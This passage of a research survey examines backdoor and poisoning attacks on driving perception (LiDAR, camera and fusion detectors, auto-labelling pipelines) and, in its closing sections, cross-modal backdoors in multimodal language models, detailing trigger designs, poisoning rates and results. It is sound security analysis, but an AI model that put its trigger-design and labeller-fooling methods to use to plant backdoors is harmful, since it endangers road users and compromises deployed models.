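| Active learning (Zhi and colleagues) | The current weights and access to samples before selection | 0.5% of the unlabelled pool | 44–48% attack success | Not reported |

The active learning attack has the lowest poisoning rate in the table, but its attacker needs the most information. Keeping the model's weights secret would block the attack as Zhi and colleagues tested it. Secrecy protects much less during pretraining and adaptation before release, because the attackers at those stages never see the victim's model. These two stages therefore look more exposed for a company with private weights, especially if it scrapes its pretraining images from the web or buys recordings from a single supplier.

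The evidence on clean training is limited and comes mostly from one experiment on CIFAR-10. A backdoor might survive because clean images contain no triggers, so the model never sees the trigger with a different class during retraining. Retraining may still weaken the link between the trigger and its target class indirectly, by changing the features.

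## Poisoned scenes in LiDAR and camera data

The attacks described so far used small images with one label each. A recording from a car contains many objects at different distances, and its labels give each object's position and size as well as its class. The trigger also has to be something an attacker can put on a road. Several groups have planted backdoors in driving data, but mostly by poisoning benchmark datasets whose labels people had already reviewed. Their results are better evidence of what a detector can learn from a poisoned scene than of how such a scene would affect self-training.

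### From one picture to a street full of points

A LiDAR point cloud is a list of the places where laser pulses hit something. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which measures how much laser light came back. A full driving scene has on the order of 100,000 points, but a distant pedestrian may account for only a few.

A 3D detector turns this list into boxes. Each box has a class, a confidence, a position, a size and a heading. Many detectors work in three steps:

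1. Sort the points into a grid. Some detectors use small blocks called voxels, while PointPillars, a popular fast detector, uses vertical columns.
2. Compute features for each cell with a neural network, based on the points inside it.
3. Propose boxes from these features and discard those below a confidence threshold.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) presented the first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They explain that image triggers don't carry over to LiDAR because an attacker can change any pixel in an image file, but can move or delete LiDAR points in the real world only by changing the shape of real objects. Adding points is much easier, since any object placed in the scene produces some, so they use an extra object as the trigger.

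A LiDAR sensor records fewer points from an object the farther away it is. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by making the number of points across the trigger's width and height inversely proportional to distance. A trigger that returns 100 points at 10 metres then returns about 25 at 20 metres and 6 at 40 metres. The viewing angle also changes as the car drives past.

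Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. *BadDet* (2022) demonstrated four kinds of backdoor on camera detectors. A trigger can make the detector report an object that isn't there, misclassify a nearby object, misclassify every object in the image, or miss an object.

### A trigger on correctly labelled cars

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tried to make a LiDAR detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They put the trigger on real cars in the training data and left the labels, both boxes and classes, unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues used the same clean-label approach with horses.

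The attacker doesn't have the victim's detector, so Parsons and Li designed the trigger on a substitute:

1. They trained a different detector, 3DSSD, on one public driving dataset and then on cars from KITTI, a standard benchmark. 3DSSD works directly on the points, which makes it possible to calculate how moving each point changes the output. Sorting points into a grid blocks this calculation.
2. They started with 250 random points in a ball two metres across and moved them until the substitute reported a car there. The loss they minimised rises when the substitute has low confidence in "car", places its box away from the trigger, or proposes too few boxes nearby.
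3. They added the finished trigger to one car in each of 16 training frames. KITTI's training set had 3,260 frames in this experiment, so the poisoning rate was 0.5%.
4. They took a PointPillars detector already trained on KITTI and trained it further on the poisoned set.

The test used 100 new frames with the trigger added to a pedestrian and another 100 with it added to a cyclist. An attack counted as a misclassification if the detector no longer found the person and reported a car within three metres of the trigger's centre. This happened for 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, or 73% on average. In another 26% of cases, the detector missed the person but didn't report a car in their place. It still detected only about 1% of the people correctly.

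Parsons and Li compared this with a ball of random points, trained and tested in the same way. The random ball disrupted every detection, but it produced a car detection in only 42% of cases and hid the person in the other 58%. Designing the trigger on the substitute therefore changed the kind of failure without making failures more common.

### How much the poisoning contributed

The 73% is hard to interpret because Parsons and Li do not report how an unpoisoned PointPillars responds to the trigger. They copied each of the 250 points four times, so the trigger added 1,000 points to a person who may have returned far fewer, which could confuse any detector. They also arranged the points so that the substitute model would detect a car, and a clean PointPillars might detect one too. In that case the trigger would work as an adversarial object, which fools a model without tampering with its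 training data, so reviewing that data would not help.

The small effect of the poisoning rate gives some reason to suspect this. With the same trigger size and density, poisoning 12% of the frames instead of 0.5% raised the misclassification rate only from 73% to 83%.

The results also come from a single training run. In a separate comparison of trigger shapes, the ball reached 61% at a poisoning rate of 2%, 12 points below the 73% at a rate of 0.5%. The other settings appear to be the same, so chance differences between runs may be large. Parsons and Li tried 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger size and point density, and 73% is near the top of the range. Even at the highest density, the median was 33%. Balls with a radius of 0.9 metres or less rarely caused the model to classify people as cars.

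The poisoned detector lost 6.1 points of mean average precision on clean scenes, ending at 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the loss to the extra training, because the detector trained with random balls lost 7.7 points. But that detector was also poisoned, so they would need one trained further on clean data to separate the effects of poisoning and extra training. A developer might notice a six-point drop whatever its cause.

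### The second detector

Parsons and Li also tested the attack on SECOND, which uses voxels. The trigger still worked, but less well. They raised the poisoning rate to 10%, enlarged the trigger, counted cars up to five metres away as successes, and loosened the criterion for counting a person as undetected. Under these conditions, the misclassification rate was 47.5%, and another 27% of the people went undetected. The random ball did better, with 56.5%.

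Those figures count any car box with a confidence of at least 0.1. When Parsons and Li required 0.5, the designed trigger still produced a car in 25.5% of cases and the random ball in 8%. On SECOND, the designed trigger therefore created fewer false cars than the random ball at the lower threshold but more at the higher one. On PointPillars, raising the threshold also turns misclassifications into disappearances. The headline figure of 73% uses the 0.1 threshold, so a driving system that ignores weak detections would detect fewer false cars and miss more people.

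Parsons and Li think the two detectors differ because of their grids. PointPillars combines all the points in a column into one cell, so a dense ball stands out whatever its vertical shape. SECOND keeps more information about height, and a ball doesn't have the profile of a car. They did not test this explanation separately, and they make no claim about transformer-based detectors.

### What a real object would have to do

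Parsons and Li inserted every trigger digitally. They have not built a physical one, so it remains untested on a road. The trigger is a ball two metres across, which is taller than most people, though they suggest that a pedestrian could wear it like a backpack or a cyclist could carry it on a rear rack. Their simulation only adds points, whereas a solid object around a person would block laser pulses and hide part of that person. It adds 1,000 points and does not reduce that number with distance, whereas the method of Chaturvedi and colleagues included such a reduction.

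The training side of the attack is equally unproven. Parsons and Li describe an attacker who can only place an object where a recording vehicle will pass. In their experiment, however, they designed the trigger on the first 600 KITTI frames that contained cars. These included the 16 poisoned frames, so they tuned the trigger on the same scenes that later went into the victim's training set. A roadside attacker would not know which scenes the company had recorded or would keep.

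*Bait and Switch* (2020) had already proposed poisoning through the scene alone, for a simpler task. The attacker puts electronic billboards near traffic lights in a town where a company is retraining its camera classifier. Each billboard changes its picture in step with the light, so the classifier can learn to use the billboard as evidence of "stop" or "go". Once the cars are in service, the attacker swaps the pictures. Human experts label all the training images, and every label is correct. A billboard next to a traffic light also looks more ordinary than a two-metre ball of reflectors.

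### Attacks that change the boxes

In the earlier LiDAR attacks, the attacker can edit annotations as well as scenes. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to miss cars with a certain object on the roof by adding the object to cars in 14% of the training samples and deleting those cars' boxes. Their attacker doesn't have the victim's training data but knows the detector's architecture, and uses a copy of the detector to find where on the roof the object changes the car's features most.

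With a ball of 0.4 metres in radius, the detector missed 92% of the cars. It missed 74% when the ball was at a randomly chosen spot on the roof. The attack still worked more than half the time with only 2% of the samples poisoned. With 14% poisoned, it was weaker against other detectors, succeeding 83% of the time against PointPillars and 63% against VoxelNet.

A car without a box is easy to spot, so Zhang and colleagues designed a second version that leaves the boxes of real cars unchanged. It adds clusters of points that don't look like cars to a person but have similar features inside the detector. These fake cars carry the trigger and have no boxes. Fifty people recruited online looked for vehicles in 50 such frames, and only 13.5% of their observations picked out the fake ones. Parsons and Li count all of this work as dirty-label, but in the second version a reviewer would have no box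 to correct. The second version succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 92% for the first.

Zhang and colleagues then tested both versions with real objects. They drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a parked black sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. With a cargo bag on the sedan's roof, the poisoned detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames, and with an exercise ball, in 97% of 130 frames. The second version's miss rates were 94% and 89%. When a cardboard box, which was not in the training data, replaced the bag, the attack still worked 76% of the time.

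The high physical rates don't mean that real triggers work better than digital ones, because the digital test covered many different cars in KITTI, while the physical tests used one sedan at close range. Consecutive frames from one approach also look similar, so 187 frames provide much less evidence than 187 independent trials would.

### How materials reflect laser light

A bag or ball on a car's roof is conspicuous, so Chaturvedi and colleagues chose a smaller trigger, a coated plate on the rear window disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. Because a small plate returns few LiDAR points, they relied on the intensity of its reflection as well as its shape.

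Polished metal reflects laser light strongly in one direction, much like a mirror, and little of it may reach the scanner if the plate is tilted. A rough, matt surface scatters light in many directions, so some comes back from almost any angle. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave each material a score:

> score = 0.2 × mirror-like reflection + 0.8 × scattered reflection

Their matt coating had values of 0.18 and 0.28, for a score of 0.26. Aluminium had 0.92 and 0.03, for a score of 0.21. They then used a standard model of rough surfaces, averaged over all angles, to calculate the intensity of the simulated trigger in the training data.

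The researchers poisoned 15% of the KITTI training samples and, in the main experiment, shrank the bounding box around each car that carried a trigger. They tested the attack on about 500 recordings of a real car with real plates on it. The average attack success rate was 93.5% across three LiDAR detectors and one detector that combines LiDAR with camera images. On the combined detector alone, it was 95.9%, compared with 63.3% for BadFusion, an earlier attack on such systems.

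The meaning of the 93.5% figure is not entirely clear. The paper defines success in this experiment as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, so the 93.5% would be an average reduction in size. But many of the reported figures match whole numbers out of 49 (93.87% is 46 of 49, and 95.91% is 47 of 49), so they may instead be the share of successes in a small test. When Chaturvedi and colleagues deleted boxes instead of shrinking them, success was 95.3% on VoxelNet but only 58.3% on the combined detector.

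The physical tests support the general claim that material matters. The matt coating reached 95.9%, copper 78.4% and three kinds of paper between 46% and 51%. But the score ranked aluminium second and paper last, while in the tests aluminium did worst, at 37.3%. Careful modelling of the intensity also added little. Random intensities in the training data gave 91.8%, four points less than the physical model.

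Chaturvedi and colleagues also adapted the attack by Zhang and colleagues to the small plate, and its success fell to between 34% and 43%, evidently because a large object had made up for the crude simulation. The material-based attack was also less successful with fewer poisoned samples. At a poisoning rate of 5%, which is still ten times the rate in *MIRAGE*, its success was 70% on VoxelNet and 65% on the combined detector.

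### Cameras and lane markings

Camera attacks can also work with or without altered labels. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made a camera detector miss objects or report objects that weren't there without changing any annotations. They report success rates above 92% on MSCOCO, a general photograph dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

The most detailed recent camera study for driving is *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Lane detectors output a set of curves instead of boxes. The researchers used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to 10% of the training images, then changed the lane labels in those images by shifting the lanes sideways by 60 pixels, rotating them by 9 degrees or deleting them. They assume the attacker has the training data and knows which model the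 victim will use.

The painted area was 40 by 40 pixels, less than 0.2% of the image. Connor and Emanuele's patch, which was used with correct labels, had to cover a far larger share. False labels tie the trigger directly to the error, which probably explains why such a small trigger is enough.

Liao and colleagues tested four lane detectors. The attack's average success rate ranged from 66.5% to 76.4% on CULane, a dataset of complex city scenes, and from 80.7% to 95.4% on TuSimple, which shows highways. The choice of trigger sometimes made little difference. On one detector, a plain white square in the corner of city images had a success rate of 66.9%, compared with 70.7% for the realistic mud.

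The physical test used real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. Across 100 images, the attack shifted the detected lanes 57% of the time, compared with 74% for the same detector in the digital test. The digital figure is for a mud trigger, so the gap reflects the change of trigger as well as the move to real roads. Simulated rain, blur or partial covering lowered the physical success rate to between 45% and 49%.

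The backdoor also survived further training, as Li and colleagues had found with backdoors in self-supervised encoders. After 50 more rounds on clean data, the 74% figure fell only to 64%. Liao and colleagues also asked a model that processes both images and text to look for anything unusual in the poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud, which is unsurprising because both are common on roads.

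*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an earlier attack on lane detection, in which the attacker is a dishonest supplier of data or labels. In one version, the poisoned images look normal and are correctly annotated, so a customer who checked the labels would find no errors.

### The attacks side by side

The poisoning rates in this table are shares of the whole training set. The success rates measure different things and come from different tests, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

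| Study | Sensor | Labels altered? | Poisoning rate | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first version | LiDAR | Yes, boxes deleted | 14% | Misses 92% of cars digitally, 96–97% physically | Both |
| Zhang and colleagues, fake cars | LiDAR | Real cars' boxes intact | 14% | Misses 75% digitally, 89–94% physically | Both |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | LiDAR, and LiDAR with camera | Yes, boxes shrunk | 15% | 93.5% success in shrinking boxes | Physical |
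| Parsons and Li, PointPillars | LiDAR | No | 0.5% | Reports 73% of people as cars, misses 26% | Digital |
| Parsons and Li, SECOND | LiDAR | No | 10% | Reports 47.5% of people as cars, misses 27% | Digital |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera | No | 5% | Over 92% success in hiding or inventing objects | Digital |
| Liao and colleagues, shifted lanes | Camera | Yes, lanes moved | 10% | 74% success digitally, 57% physically | Both |

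The three groups that ran physical tests used real triggers only after training. They made the poisoned training data by editing existing recordings. None of them placed an object beside a road, recorded it with a passing car and trained a detector on the result. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known incidents of real poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicles.

### The missing test with machine-made labels

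Nearly all these attacks poison supervised training, in which the labels come with the data. With auto-labelling, a model generates the labels after the attacker has altered the scene, which would affect some attacks differently from others.

Attacks that delete or shrink boxes are harder when a labelling model draws the boxes, because the attacker can't edit them directly. If someone drives past with a cargo bag on the roof and the model labels the car correctly, that box would train the detector to recognise cars carrying bags, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attacker would need the labelling model itself to make the mistake. The fake cars of Zhang and colleagues could even backfire. They have features similar to those of real cars, so a labelling model might put boxes around them and train the detector to associate the trigger with cars.

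The clean-label attack by Parsons and Li fits self-training much better, because it only needs the labelling model to recognise a car as a car. But they adapted it from Narcissus, which failed on unlabelled images in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the altered images often got the wrong pseudo-label. A ball of 1,000 extra points might likewise make a labelling model miss the car or draw its box in the wrong place. The points are arranged to look like a car, though, which could instead increase the model's confidence in the correct label. Parsons and Li didn't measure how detectors label a car with the trigger on it, but this would be fairly easy to test.

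The labelling pipeline could also hinder an attack. If it combines several detectors and tracks objects over time, as in the Munich bicycle project, a trigger that confused one detector in one frame might not affect the final label. Such a pipeline would help a clean-label attack, however, by making the correct label more likely.

A few studies come closer to unreviewed data. *SSL-OTA* (2024) plants backdoors in object detectors through encoders pretrained with self-supervised learning, but developers then train these detectors on labelled boxes. BadMDA, Parsons and Li's 2025 attack, hides objects from LiDAR detectors during adaptation to new data. The attacker is a vehicle that exchanges internal features with the victim and knows part of the victim's model, so the poison doesn't arrive through recorded scenes. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point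 Cloud* (2026) examines whether generating extra training data strengthens or weakens poison in public point-cloud datasets, but measures the effect on classification.

Abbasi and colleagues list outsourced data, outsourced models, fine-tuning of pretrained models and self-supervised learning as settings for backdoors in object detectors, but they do not list self-training. No published study appears to have followed an object carrying a backdoor trigger from a recorded driving scene, through a labelling model, and into the detector trained on its labels.

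## How poisoning crosses from one sensor type to another

A labelling model often uses data from a different sensor than the detector it helps train. For example, a camera model labels a cyclist in an image, and a LiDAR detector then trains on that label. An attacker might therefore poison the LiDAR detector through a camera image.

Poisoning can cross between modalities (types of input such as camera images, LiDAR point clouds, text or audio) in three ways. An image labeller can assign wrong labels to LiDAR data. A detector that fuses camera and LiDAR input can learn a trigger from the images and then predict a wrong 3D box. A model that maps several modalities into a shared internal space can respond to a backdoor trigger in a modality that nobody poisoned. Researchers have demonstrated the fusion attack on driving data, but the shared-space attack only in models that produce text. Nobody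 appears to have tested the labelling route from end to end, although it is the most relevant to training on unreviewed data.

### From an image to a label on a LiDAR point

Image models learn from enormous web collections and can recognise far more kinds of objects than LiDAR models can. Ošep, Meinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call SAL*, used this to train a LiDAR model without any manual labels. Their method, SAL, needs a car whose cameras and LiDAR are calibrated, meaning that their positions and angles relative to each other are known. It works as follows:

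1. SAM, an image model that outlines objects without naming them, draws a mask around each object in the photograph. Where masks overlap, SAL keeps whole objects and drops their parts.
2. CLIP, the public model that matches pictures with words, produces a token for each mask. A token here is a list of numbers that describes what the masked region shows.
3. SAL calculates where each LiDAR point falls in the photograph. The points inside a mask become one LiDAR object and inherit the mask's token.
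4. Imperfect calibration and timing leave some points with the wrong object. SAL therefore also groups the points by density, and if a group closely matches a projected mask, the group replaces it. The token stays the same.
5. A LiDAR model learns to predict both the objects and their tokens. Once trained, it needs no camera. It classifies an object by comparing the predicted token with CLIP's tokens for words such as "cyclist".

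Step 3 is ordinary geometry. For a point *x* metres to the right of the camera, *y* metres below it and *z* metres ahead, a simple camera model gives

> column = centre column + *f* × *x*/*z*
>
> row = centre row + *f* × *y*/*z*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its centre at column 960 and row 540. A point on a cyclist 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 0.5 metres down lands at column 960 + 1,000 × 2/20 = 1,060 and row 540 + 1,000 × 0.5/20 = 565. If the cyclist's mask covers that pixel, the point gets the cyclist's token.

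A point on a parked car 40 metres ahead, 4 metres to the right and 1 metre down lands on the same pixel and gets the same token. The camera can capture only one of these points, but a LiDAR mounted higher may record both. The clustering in step 4 helps separate them and can correct which points belong to an object, but no step compares the token with the object's shape. If CLIP misclassifies the cyclist as a van, the LiDAR data will contain an accurately outlined cyclist with a van's token.

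SAL's labels are incomplete even without an attacker. On SemanticKITTI, a driving dataset that SAL uses with a single camera, only 14% of the points get a label. During training, SAL fills out the scene with copies of the labelled wedge in front of the car, rotated around the vertical axis. This would presumably copy any wrong token inside the wedge too. The finished model separated objects 91% as well as supervised models. When it also had to classify them, it reached only 42% of supervised performance on SemanticKITTI and 54% on nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras.

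### Class names and two-way labelling

*VESPA* (Tempfli, Rivera and Lienkamp, 2025) describes a pipeline that passes on a class name instead of the token that SAL passes on. The image detector Grounding DINO searches each photograph for listed classes, such as "car" and "pedestrian", and the pipeline keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. SAM turns these boxes into masks, and the LiDAR points inside each mask form an object. Clustering removes stray points, and the pipeline fits a 3D box around the rest. A LiDAR detector then trains on these 3D boxes.

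In VESPA, the class name also affects the box. The pipeline uses the typical width of the class to decide which points belong together, and it enlarges boxes that are much too small for the class. A pedestrian that the image model mislabels as a truck could end up with a truck-sized box. VESPA also requires matching class names when it merges views from several cameras or follows an object from frame to frame. These checks would catch a label that changes between views but miss the same wrong label repeated in every view.

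Two sensor types can also label data for each other. *Cross-Modal Distillation for 2D/3D Multi-Object Discovery from 2D motion* (Lahlali, Kara et al., 2025) presents xMOD, which has one teacher and one student for camera images and another pair for LiDAR. Each teacher labels data for the student that uses the other sensor. The teacher's own weights are a running average of the weights of the student that uses the same sensor.

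xMOD trains each sensor's student on outlines from the other sensor's teacher to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency of self-training to reinforce its own mistakes. Cameras work poorly at night and LiDAR works poorly on surfaces that reflect little light, so the two teachers often make different errors. But a planted error could still spread between the sensors. A false outline from the image teacher would train the LiDAR student, whose weights are used to update the LiDAR teacher. That teacher labels data for the image student, so the error could return to the camera model. The loss gives the pixels of a confident outline up to twice the usual weight. Both students also learn from outlines of moving objects that come only from camera video, so a false outline there would affect both directly. xMOD's outlines have no class names, so an attacker could at most make it detect a nonexistent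 object or miss a real one.

### If an object in the scene fools the labeller

With a camera labeller, an attacker might get the result of a dirty-label attack by fooling the labeller and never touching a file.

Suppose a company labels its recordings with a pipeline like VESPA and trains a LiDAR-only detector on the result. An attacker's bicycle carries a cargo box with an unusual shape and a printed surface that makes the image model mistake the bicycle and rider for a vehicle. A recording car drives past, and with invented numbers, the following happens:

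1. The image model outputs "vehicle" with a confidence of 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.3.
2. The mask contains 80 LiDAR points. Clustering removes ten that belong to a wall behind the bicycle, leaving 70 on the bicycle, the rider and the cargo box.
3. The pipeline draws a 3D box around these points and saves it as "vehicle".
4. The LiDAR detector trains on the points and the label, without the photograph. Most cyclists in the data have the correct label, so the unusual shape of the cargo box is the best clue that this one should be a "vehicle".

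If the detector learns that clue, it may later report any cyclist with a cargo box of that shape as a vehicle, even without the printed surface, which was needed only to fool the labeller. The training set now contains the same false label that a dirty-label attacker would have written.

The object must both fool the camera and noticeably change the LiDAR points. A flat sticker that fools the camera but barely changes the LiDAR points would produce mislabelled cyclists who look like all the others in the LiDAR data. The detector would then have no distinctive feature to associate with the error, and training might average it out.

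This attacker also has less control than someone who edits labels, because the attacker can only use mistakes that the image model can be made to repeat from many angles. The LiDAR attack by Zhang and colleagues, which deleted boxes, still worked more than half the time with 2% of the training samples poisoned. That would be 2,000 frames in a set of 100,000. If each encounter with the bicycle produced 50 usable frames, the attacker would need 40 encounters, and probably more, since frames from one encounter look much alike.

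Hiding an object may be easier than getting it misnamed. If something on the bicycle pushes the image model's confidence below 0.3, the pipeline saves no box, and the detector may learn to treat the bicycle's points as background.

### The nearest direct test

Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, attacked SegGPT, an automatic labeller, and then trained another model on its labels. SegGPT receives an example photograph with its objects coloured in and colours the objects in new photographs the same way. The attacker can submit photographs and see the coloured results, but doesn't know SegGPT's weights or which example the company will use.

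The attack makes small changes to a photograph until SegGPT paints the objects in the background colour, so that they disappear from the labels. In the main test, no pixel changed by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. On average, 14.8% of the original object area remained in the output, and the median was 0.2%. Random changes and two other generic attacks of the same strength removed at most about 1% of that area. Testing the labeller with ordinary noise is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave under attack.

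Hu and colleagues then used SegGPT to label 120 photographs and trained a smaller segmentation model on those labels. When they attacked 30% of the photographs, the smaller model's mean average precision on clean images fell from 0.761 to 0.281. The test used only 30 validation images, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise. The result confirms that an attacker can damage a model by changing only the labeller's input.

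The test differs from the bicycle example. The attack planted no backdoor and instead lowered the model's overall accuracy, which a developer would notice. It also involved no LiDAR. The attacker changed pixels in image files, which allows much more precise control over the image than placing an object beside a road. At the full setting, the attack needed about 39,000 queries per photograph, or roughly 1.4 million for the 36 attacked photographs.

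Some labelling pipelines would also be harder to fool. *UniLiPs* (2026), by Ghilotti, Brucker and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and two universities, combines the outputs of several image models for each mask, including three copies of one model trained on different datasets. It applies the label only to LiDAR points that the camera could plausibly have recorded, which prevents errors like the one with the parked car. The pipeline also builds a 3D map from many scans, counts how often each point in the map receives each label, and lets points within 20 centimetres of one another influence each other's labels.

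These steps would probably remove the wrong label produced by a printed surface that fools one model from one angle. But Ghilotti and colleagues designed them to remove noise and didn't test them against an attacker. If a surface misled most of the image models in most frames, the wrong label would win the vote, and the neighbourhood step could then spread it to nearby points.

The label route is plausible but untested, although most of its individual steps have some support. The published pipelines copy image labels to LiDAR points, LiDAR detectors can learn backdoors from false labels, and attackers can fool an image labeller digitally. However, no published study appears to show that a physical object can fool such a labeller consistently enough for this route to work, or that a LiDAR detector trained on the resulting labels learns the object's shape as a trigger.

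### A trigger in the image and an error in 3D

Many detectors use both sensors while driving, so a camera trigger can affect them even when no labelling model is involved. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) planted such a backdoor. Other attacks instead fool a clean model on the road, such as the one in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), which gives both sensors matching evidence of an object that isn't there.

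The detectors in *BadFusion* process the camera image with a neural network and project each LiDAR point onto the image. They give each point the camera features from the spot where it lands, then search for objects in 3D. Two things weaken an ordinary image trigger during this process.

The detector uses camera features only where LiDAR points land on the image, and these points are sparse, so it ignores most of the image. A 15-by-15-pixel trigger has 225 pixels, but perhaps only nine LiDAR points land on it, in different places each time. If the trigger has a colourful pattern, the nine spots might be mostly red in one frame and mostly blue in the next, so the detector has no stable pattern to learn. This is a simplification, since each camera feature also depends on neighbouring pixels.

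Chaturvedi and colleagues moved the trigger to the part of each vehicle where the LiDAR points are densest and made it a single colour so that the nine spots look the same wherever they land. An attacker may not have LiDAR data when applying the trigger, so they also trained an image model to predict the densest area from the photograph. Using its predictions lowered the attack's success rate by at most two percentage points.

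BadFusion poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data and shrank the labelled boxes of vehicles with the trigger. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of BadFusion and three earlier image attacks against three fusion detectors.

| Detector | BadFusion | OptimizedTrigger | BadDet | UntarOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 95.3 | 49.5 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Focals Conv-F | 90.5 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
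| EPNet | 92.4 | 95.5 | 5.9 | 92.0 |

The results for Focals Conv-F support the explanation best. The earlier attacks hardly worked on it, while accuracy on clean data stayed near 95%. On MVX-Net, the earlier attacks seem to have partly succeeded, but they also cut the detector's mean average precision on clean data from 93.8% to between 18.9% and 65.0%. A detector this inaccurate may draw small boxes even without a trigger.

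On EPNet, two of the three earlier attacks worked about as well as BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to EPNet using continuous rather than sparse image features. Fusion therefore protects against ordinary image triggers only in some designs.

The attack left the LiDAR points unchanged. They still outlined a full-sized car when the detector drew a smaller box, so correct data from one sensor did not prevent the error. This is a problem for any safety argument that treats the two sensors as independent checks on each other.

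Small changes to the trigger made the attack much less effective. Enlarging it to 20 by 20 pixels cut success on MVX-Net from 95.3% to 62.4%, and adding a few pixels in other colours cut it to 79.5%. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that a larger trigger looks less consistent after projection. It is unclear whether the percentages give the share of boxes that shrank or the average shrinkage, and the same is true of the group's later tests with coated plates.

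The tests in *BadFusion* were digital, although the trigger is meant to work as a sticker on a car. In their later paper, Chaturvedi and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for neglecting the gap between digital and physical conditions.

### BadFusion without access to the labels

BadFusion assumes that the attacker can change annotations, which rules out someone who only contributes recordings. Parsons and Li left all annotations unchanged but attacked a detector that uses only LiDAR. None of these studies combined the two approaches by trying a clean-label attack on a fusion detector.

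With machine-made labels, the sticker itself would have to cause the wrong box. If it made the labeller draw boxes that were too small, the fusion detector would receive the same training data as in *BadFusion*. A plain single-colour sticker seems unlikely to have that effect on a good image model. The attacker would need a design that fools the labeller and remains recognisable after projection, but projection tends to break up the fine patterns typical of attacks on image models.

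The studies also disagree about what happens if the labeller misses the car. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that deleting boxes from the labels is ineffective because the loss has nothing to optimise for a box that isn't there. They instead moved the boxes away from the cars, which made the cars disappear 90% to 95% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues had made a LiDAR detector miss 92% of the cars by deleting the boxes. The two studies used different detectors and triggers, and detectors vary in how strongly they penalise detections where the labels show nothing. Missing boxes are a common labelling error, so it matters which result applies to a given detector.

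### One backdoor for several kinds of input

Some models convert images, audio and text into lists of numbers in one shared space. This lets a language model answer questions about an image or an audio clip. It may also let an image activate a backdoor that somebody planted using audio.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study from May, attacked the connector. This small network translates the output of an image or audio encoder into a form that the language model can use. Developers often download it ready-made, and in this study the attacker is the one who supplies it. The attack has three steps:

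1. The attacker takes one sample from a single modality, such as a photograph, and makes 49 altered copies. The connector trains on these 50 samples, for which the language model should answer "This is a backdoor", and on 450 clean ones. The encoder and the language model don't change.
2. The attacker averages the connector's outputs for the poisoned samples. The result is a point in the shared space that leads to the planted answer.
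3. For an input from another modality, the attacker calculates small changes that move its representation close to that point.

The third step brought the representations very close together. The cosine similarity between inputs and the planted point (1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.19 to 0.54 before the changes and was at least 0.95 afterwards. The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the full planted answer.

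| Model | Poisoned through | Activated by image | Activated by audio | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0 | 61.0 | not applicable |
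| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0 | 100.0 | not applicable |

Clean inputs never produced the planted answer. The attack was weakest on ChatBridge, which uses a different type of connector, even though the attacker ran 12,000 optimisation steps on each input instead of 500. Each figure is the best result within the allowed limits. The text column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attacker changed the numbers that represent the text, and the changed numbers might not correspond to any actual words.

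To activate this backdoor, the attacker calculates new changes for every input, using copies of the encoder and the poisoned connector. It therefore has no trigger in the usual sense of one fixed pattern, such as a patch or a cargo box, that works on many inputs. The poisoning creates a convenient target, and an adversarial attack then moves the input to it.

### From a trigger word to an image

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) used images to activate text backdoors already present in language models. They fine-tuned 13 image-and-text models on text alone, so the part that processes images stayed clean. They made 16 versions of each model, one for each combination of four planted behaviours and four types of text trigger, or 208 in total.

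Their explanation is that many such models place image and text representations in a single sequence and process them the same way. If part of an image has nearly the same representation as the trigger word, the language model should react as if the word were there. The attacker needs the model's weights and the original trigger word.

They compared the image's effect with that of the word:

> relative improvement = (success with image − success without trigger) / (success with word − success without trigger)

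If the planted behaviour appears 5% of the time without a trigger, 85% with the word and 65% with the image, the word adds 80 percentage points and the image adds 60, so the score is 60/80, or 0.75. This formula applies when the image increases the behaviour. Most scores were above zero, which means only that the image had some effect. Some were above 1, which means that the image worked better than the word. The analysis excluded 26 of the 208 models because they gave empty or non-English answers or showed the planted behaviour all the time.

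Finding a suitable image was often difficult. In a test of eight of the models with 100 photographs each, the method found no working image for three models within 500 steps. For two others, it succeeded with only four photographs. Success rates for the remaining three were 48%, 83% and 100%. Preliminary results suggest that the attack works less well on models that process images and text separately and connect them through cross-attention.

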